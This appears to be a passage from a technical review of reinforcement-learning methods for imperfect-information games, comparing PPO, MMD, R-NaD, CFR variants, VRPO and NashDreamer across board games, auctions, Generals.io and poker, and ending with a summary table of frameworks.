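The entropy bonus had a large effect. On average, the best coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults for PPO in seven widely used libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Anyone who ran PPO on these games with default settings would probably have concluded that it doesn't work. Setting the coefficient too high also hurts performance. In Fan and Farina's tests on abrupt dark hex, PPO's exploitability was 0.110 with an initial coefficient of 0.05 and 0.226 with 0.2.

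### Reasons for caution

Rudolph and colleagues write that their results clearly support their hypothesis but do not establish it. The four board games are much alike, since all hide moves rather than cards, involve no chance and give rewards only at the end. The researchers do not expect the same ranking, or the same best entropy coefficients, in every game.

They also tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO and a single neural version of CFR, although dozens of variants exist. All methods still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps, so a longer run might change the ranking. The comparison remains unresolved for newer variants. For instance, the experiments in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* include two older policy gradient methods but not PPO or MMD.

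Samuel Sokota, the lead designer of MMD, co-authored the study. The default entropy coefficient for all three generic methods, 0.05, came from his earlier work on MMD, which had used two of the study's five games. Several defaults for NFSP and R-NaD came from examples for Leduc poker. The study searched from 1/8 to 8 times the default, which favours methods whose defaults are already close to good values. But ESCHER's defaults came mostly from its own experiments on phantom tic-tac-toe and a larger dark hex, and it still did badly. The researchers published every run and all the code, so supporters of the other methods can look for better settings.

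### Auctions, and a second look at R-NaD

Takeover auctions, in which bidders compete for a company without knowing what it is worth to their rivals, provide a test outside board games. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) uses a three-round auction with about 6,655 states, small enough for exact calculations. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, with consistent results across all five seeds. PPO was competitive, but its results varied with the seed, and NFSP did not converge within the budget. A simpler deep policy gradient method levelled off near 0.37, so not all policy gradient methods perform well here. Exact CFR had reached 0.0069 when the comparison ended, but it reached that level faster than PPG did and would have gone lower with more time.

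The policy gradient scores measure an average of policies from late in training, not the final network, and this average is easy to compute only in a game small enough to tabulate. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), another auction benchmark, scores policy gradients in the same way. It also searched for good learning rates for PPO, PPG and a simpler policy gradient, while Deep CFR and NFSP kept their authors' recommended settings, adapted to a short run. Rudolph and his co-authors had suspected that PPO looked weak because nobody tuned it properly, but in this benchmark Deep CFR and NFSP had that disadvantage.

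Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, suspect that R-NaD performed poorly because of its update rule, which researchers have refined much less than ordinary policy gradients, and not because of its moving magnet. Their method keeps the moving magnet and puts the penalty directly into a PPO-style objective. They report exploitability comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods in Leduc poker, dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe.

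Yu and his co-authors also prove that an idealised version, which solves each regularised game with MMD before moving the magnet, gets closer to equilibrium each time the magnet moves and converges. With a KL penalty, the proof requires an equilibrium that gives every deterministic policy some probability, and Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium. The practical algorithm has no such guarantee. Their experiments leave out neural versions of CFR because the 2025 benchmark had found these weaker than MMD and R-NaD.

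Some researchers still use NFSP rather than plain policy gradients alone. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) presents ten fast implementations of poker variants, bluffing games and team games such as Werewolf. For most of its larger games, the baseline is reinforcement learning combined with NFSP.

### Removing noise from the updates

Fan and Farina accept policy gradients as the starting point and try to improve them. PPO needs an estimate of each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average. Its usual estimator, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the surprises that follow the action:

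$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge0}\lambda^k\big[r_{t+k}+V(s_{t+k+1})-V(s_{t+k})\big].$$

Here $V(s)$ is the predicted value of position $s$, $r$ is the reward, and $\lambda$ controls how much weight later prediction errors get. In a single-agent task, the policy becomes less random as it improves, so later actions add less noise. In a game with hidden information, players must keep randomizing their actions even at equilibrium, so the noise remains.

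Matching pennies is the simplest case. Suppose both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Player 1 chooses heads, and player 2 then chooses without seeing player 1's coin. The true advantage of heads is 0, but the estimate with $\lambda=1$ is 1 when player 2 matches and −1 otherwise, even if $V$ is perfectly accurate. The update therefore makes player 1 more or less likely to choose heads depending on player 2's random choice.

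Fan and Farina's estimator, Q-boosting, instead predicts a value $Q(s,a)$ for every action and uses

$$\hat A_t=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)+\sum_{k\ge0}\lambda^k\big[r_{t+k}+V(s_{t+k+1})-Q(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\big],$$

where $V(s)$ is now the average of $Q(s,a)$ under the current policy. With accurate predictions, every term in the sum is zero, because $Q$ already accounts for the action that the player took. The estimate in matching pennies is then exactly 0. With inaccurate predictions, prediction errors take the place of the noise. Fan and Farina prove that Q-boosting has a smaller mean squared error than the usual estimator with perfect values, provided that its own predictions are accurate enough and later actions differ in value.

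Fan and Farina call PPO with this estimator variance-reduced policy optimisation, or VRPO. During training, the network that predicts $Q$ takes both players' hidden information as input, while each player's policy receives only that player's own. VRPO reached an exploitability of 0.079 in abrupt dark hex, compared with 0.124 for the best of four policy gradient baselines. The corresponding figures were 0.090 and 0.117 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, and 0.092 and 0.111 in Liar's Dice. They report an improvement of more than 15% in every game, with about 5% more computation.

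The size of VRPO's lead depends on the regularisation strength. The default coefficient of 0.1 was the best of four values for VRPO in all three games, but several baselines did better with 0.05. If each method uses its best tested value, VRPO's lead over the strongest baseline shrinks to 9%, 14% and 3%, and the 3% lead is within the noise.

VRPO also works in games too large for exact measurement. In *dou dizhu*, it beat the program PerfectDou by 0.152 points per deal, the same margin as Ataraxos without search. In heads-up no-limit hold'em, it played a million hands against Slumbot without searching during play and won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand, though Fan and Farina do not call this a decisive win.

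### Learning the rules of the game

All these methods need a lot of play, which is a problem if each game runs on a slow simulator or a real computer network. Holeček and Lisý's NashDreamer learns a model of the game from real play, then trains its policies partly on games that the model generates. Any policy gradient method can do the training.

The model needs both players' actions as input. A player who sees only its own actions cannot tell whether an outcome results from the rules or from the opponent's habits, and a model that depends on those habits becomes wrong when the opponent changes. When both actions are recorded, nine observations, one for each pair of actions, are enough to tabulate the rules of rock-paper-scissors. In a version where paper doubles the stakes, a model given both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while the error of a model given only one player's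 actions grew during training.

In phantom tic-tac-toe, NashDreamer with R-NaD matched the final exploitability of ordinary R-NaD using about a quarter as much real play. For two larger games, Holeček and Lisý trained PPO opponents against the finished policies and recorded the most that any of them could win. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on NashConv at the end of training.

| Method | 13-card Goofspiel | Battleship |
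|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| MMD with learned model | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| R-NaD | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| R-NaD with learned model | 0.17 | 1.17 |

Without a learned model, R-NaD did much better than MMD in Goofspiel, the opposite of what the 2025 benchmark would suggest. MMD used the same generic settings in every game, so tuning might close the gap. Still, the result supports the warning that rankings from 3×3 boards may not hold in other games.

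The model helped only one of the two methods in each game, and in Leduc poker, the default version of NashDreamer did worse than no model because it never learned to distinguish the possible deals. Holeček and Lisý prove that their training objective, which they took from the single-agent Dreamer programs, can favour a model that ignores the outcome of chance events. This matters little when randomness only changes a few pixels on a screen, but a poker hand depends on the deal. NashDreamer converges to a Nash equilibrium if the model is perfect and fixed and R-NaD's updates are exact, but these conditions are never all met in practice.

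### Plain self-play in a real-time strategy game

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) tested how far the simple approach extends. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base. They move at the same time, twice a second, and see only their own cells and the cells next to them. AlphaStar had used a league of past agents for a game of this kind, but the new agent played only against its current self. It was trained using PPO with an entropy bonus and rewarded only for winning or losing. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

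A random player almost never finds the enemy base, so the researchers began training with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. Two other additions helped:

- The agent learned only from the quarter of its moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative. Many of the rest came from games that were already decided. This halved the time per training iteration.
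- For actual play, the researchers averaged the network's weights over roughly the last thousand iterations. From iteration 4,000 on, the averaged network was always stronger than the latest one, by 65 Elo points on average. Averaging weights presumably works here because consecutive versions of the same network are so similar.

The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public server and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games there. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier learning program that had used human games, extra rewards for intermediate goals and a small population of opponents. It lost the other game because of a failed connection.

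Straka and colleagues showed that superhuman play in this game does not require a league. A league might still help, since they did not train a population method with the same network and computing power for comparison. They also did not train an adversary against the finished agent, so it may have a weakness like KataGo's.

### Language models

Rudolph and colleagues report that methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR are already used in applications including language-model alignment and red teaming, in which one model searches for another's faults. If the hypothesis holds in these applications, simpler policy gradients could replace those methods. However, the convergence theorems do not apply to a language model that learns by self-play. Fan and Farina note that neither PPO nor VRPO has a general convergence theorem for neural networks, which include language models.

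Even in theory, a penalty for moving away from the original model would make that model a fixed magnet, and training would lead only to a regularised equilibrium. The guarantees for zero-sum games also would not cover negotiations.

### The frameworks side by side

In the table, "zero-sum" refers to two-player zero-sum games.

| Framework | What it needs | What is proved, and for which iterate | Games covered | Performance |
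|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent policy gradients without regularisation | Own observations, actions and rewards | Last iterate reaches a Nash equilibrium with small steps; can cycle in zero-sum games | Markov potential games | Poor with unfamiliar partners in laser tag |
| Fictitious play | Exact best responses to average play | Average converges, but no single rate exponent holds for all games | Zero-sum, potential games | Slow in the large board games |
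| NFSP | Sampled games, two networks per player | Nothing | – | Good in Leduc, usually behind tuned policy gradients in larger games |
| Double oracle | Exact best responses, solver for the restricted game | Final mixture is an equilibrium, sometimes after exponentially many rounds | Finite games | Fast if few policies matter; exploitability can rise on the way |
| PSRO | A reinforcement learner, payoff table | Final mixture is nearly unexploitable if responses and payoffs are accurate | Zero-sum | Weak in the 2025 benchmark; AlphaStar used a related league |
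| Joint PSRO | Exact best responses, a shared random signal | Final joint distribution is a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium | Any number of players | Works in small games |
| CFR | Repeated passes through the game tree, perfect recall | Average converges at $1/\sqrt T$; outside zero-sum games, only to coarse correlated equilibria | Zero-sum | Best where the game fits in memory; essentially solved limit hold'em |
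| Neural CFR | Sampled games, in some versions a simulator | For Deep CFR, a regret bound with an error term that does not shrink | Zero-sum | ESCHER weak in the benchmark; newer variants not tested there |
| R-NaD | Sampled games, a moving magnet | Successive magnets converge if each regularised game is solved exactly | Zero-sum games whose equilibria all use every action | Expert Stratego; mixed results in benchmarks |
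| MMD | Action values, a magnet | Last iterate converges linearly to a regularised equilibrium | Zero-sum, in matrix or sequence form | Among the best neural methods in the benchmark |
| PPO, PPG and VRPO with a strong entropy bonus | Sampled games, careful tuning | Nothing for neural networks | – | Among the least exploitable neural methods in the benchmark games; PPO superhuman in Generals.io |
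| AlphaZero | The rules, no hidden information | No bound on the trained program's exploitability | – | Superhuman in chess and Go, but similar Go programs lose to trained adversaries |
| Search over public belief states | A list of all hidden states, a value network | Exploitability bound that grows with the network's error | Zero-sum | Beat poker professionals |
| Search by single updates | A model that samples hidden states | Approaches the update it imitates; improvement proved only for cooperative games | Cooperative games | Ataraxos beat a Stratego world champion |
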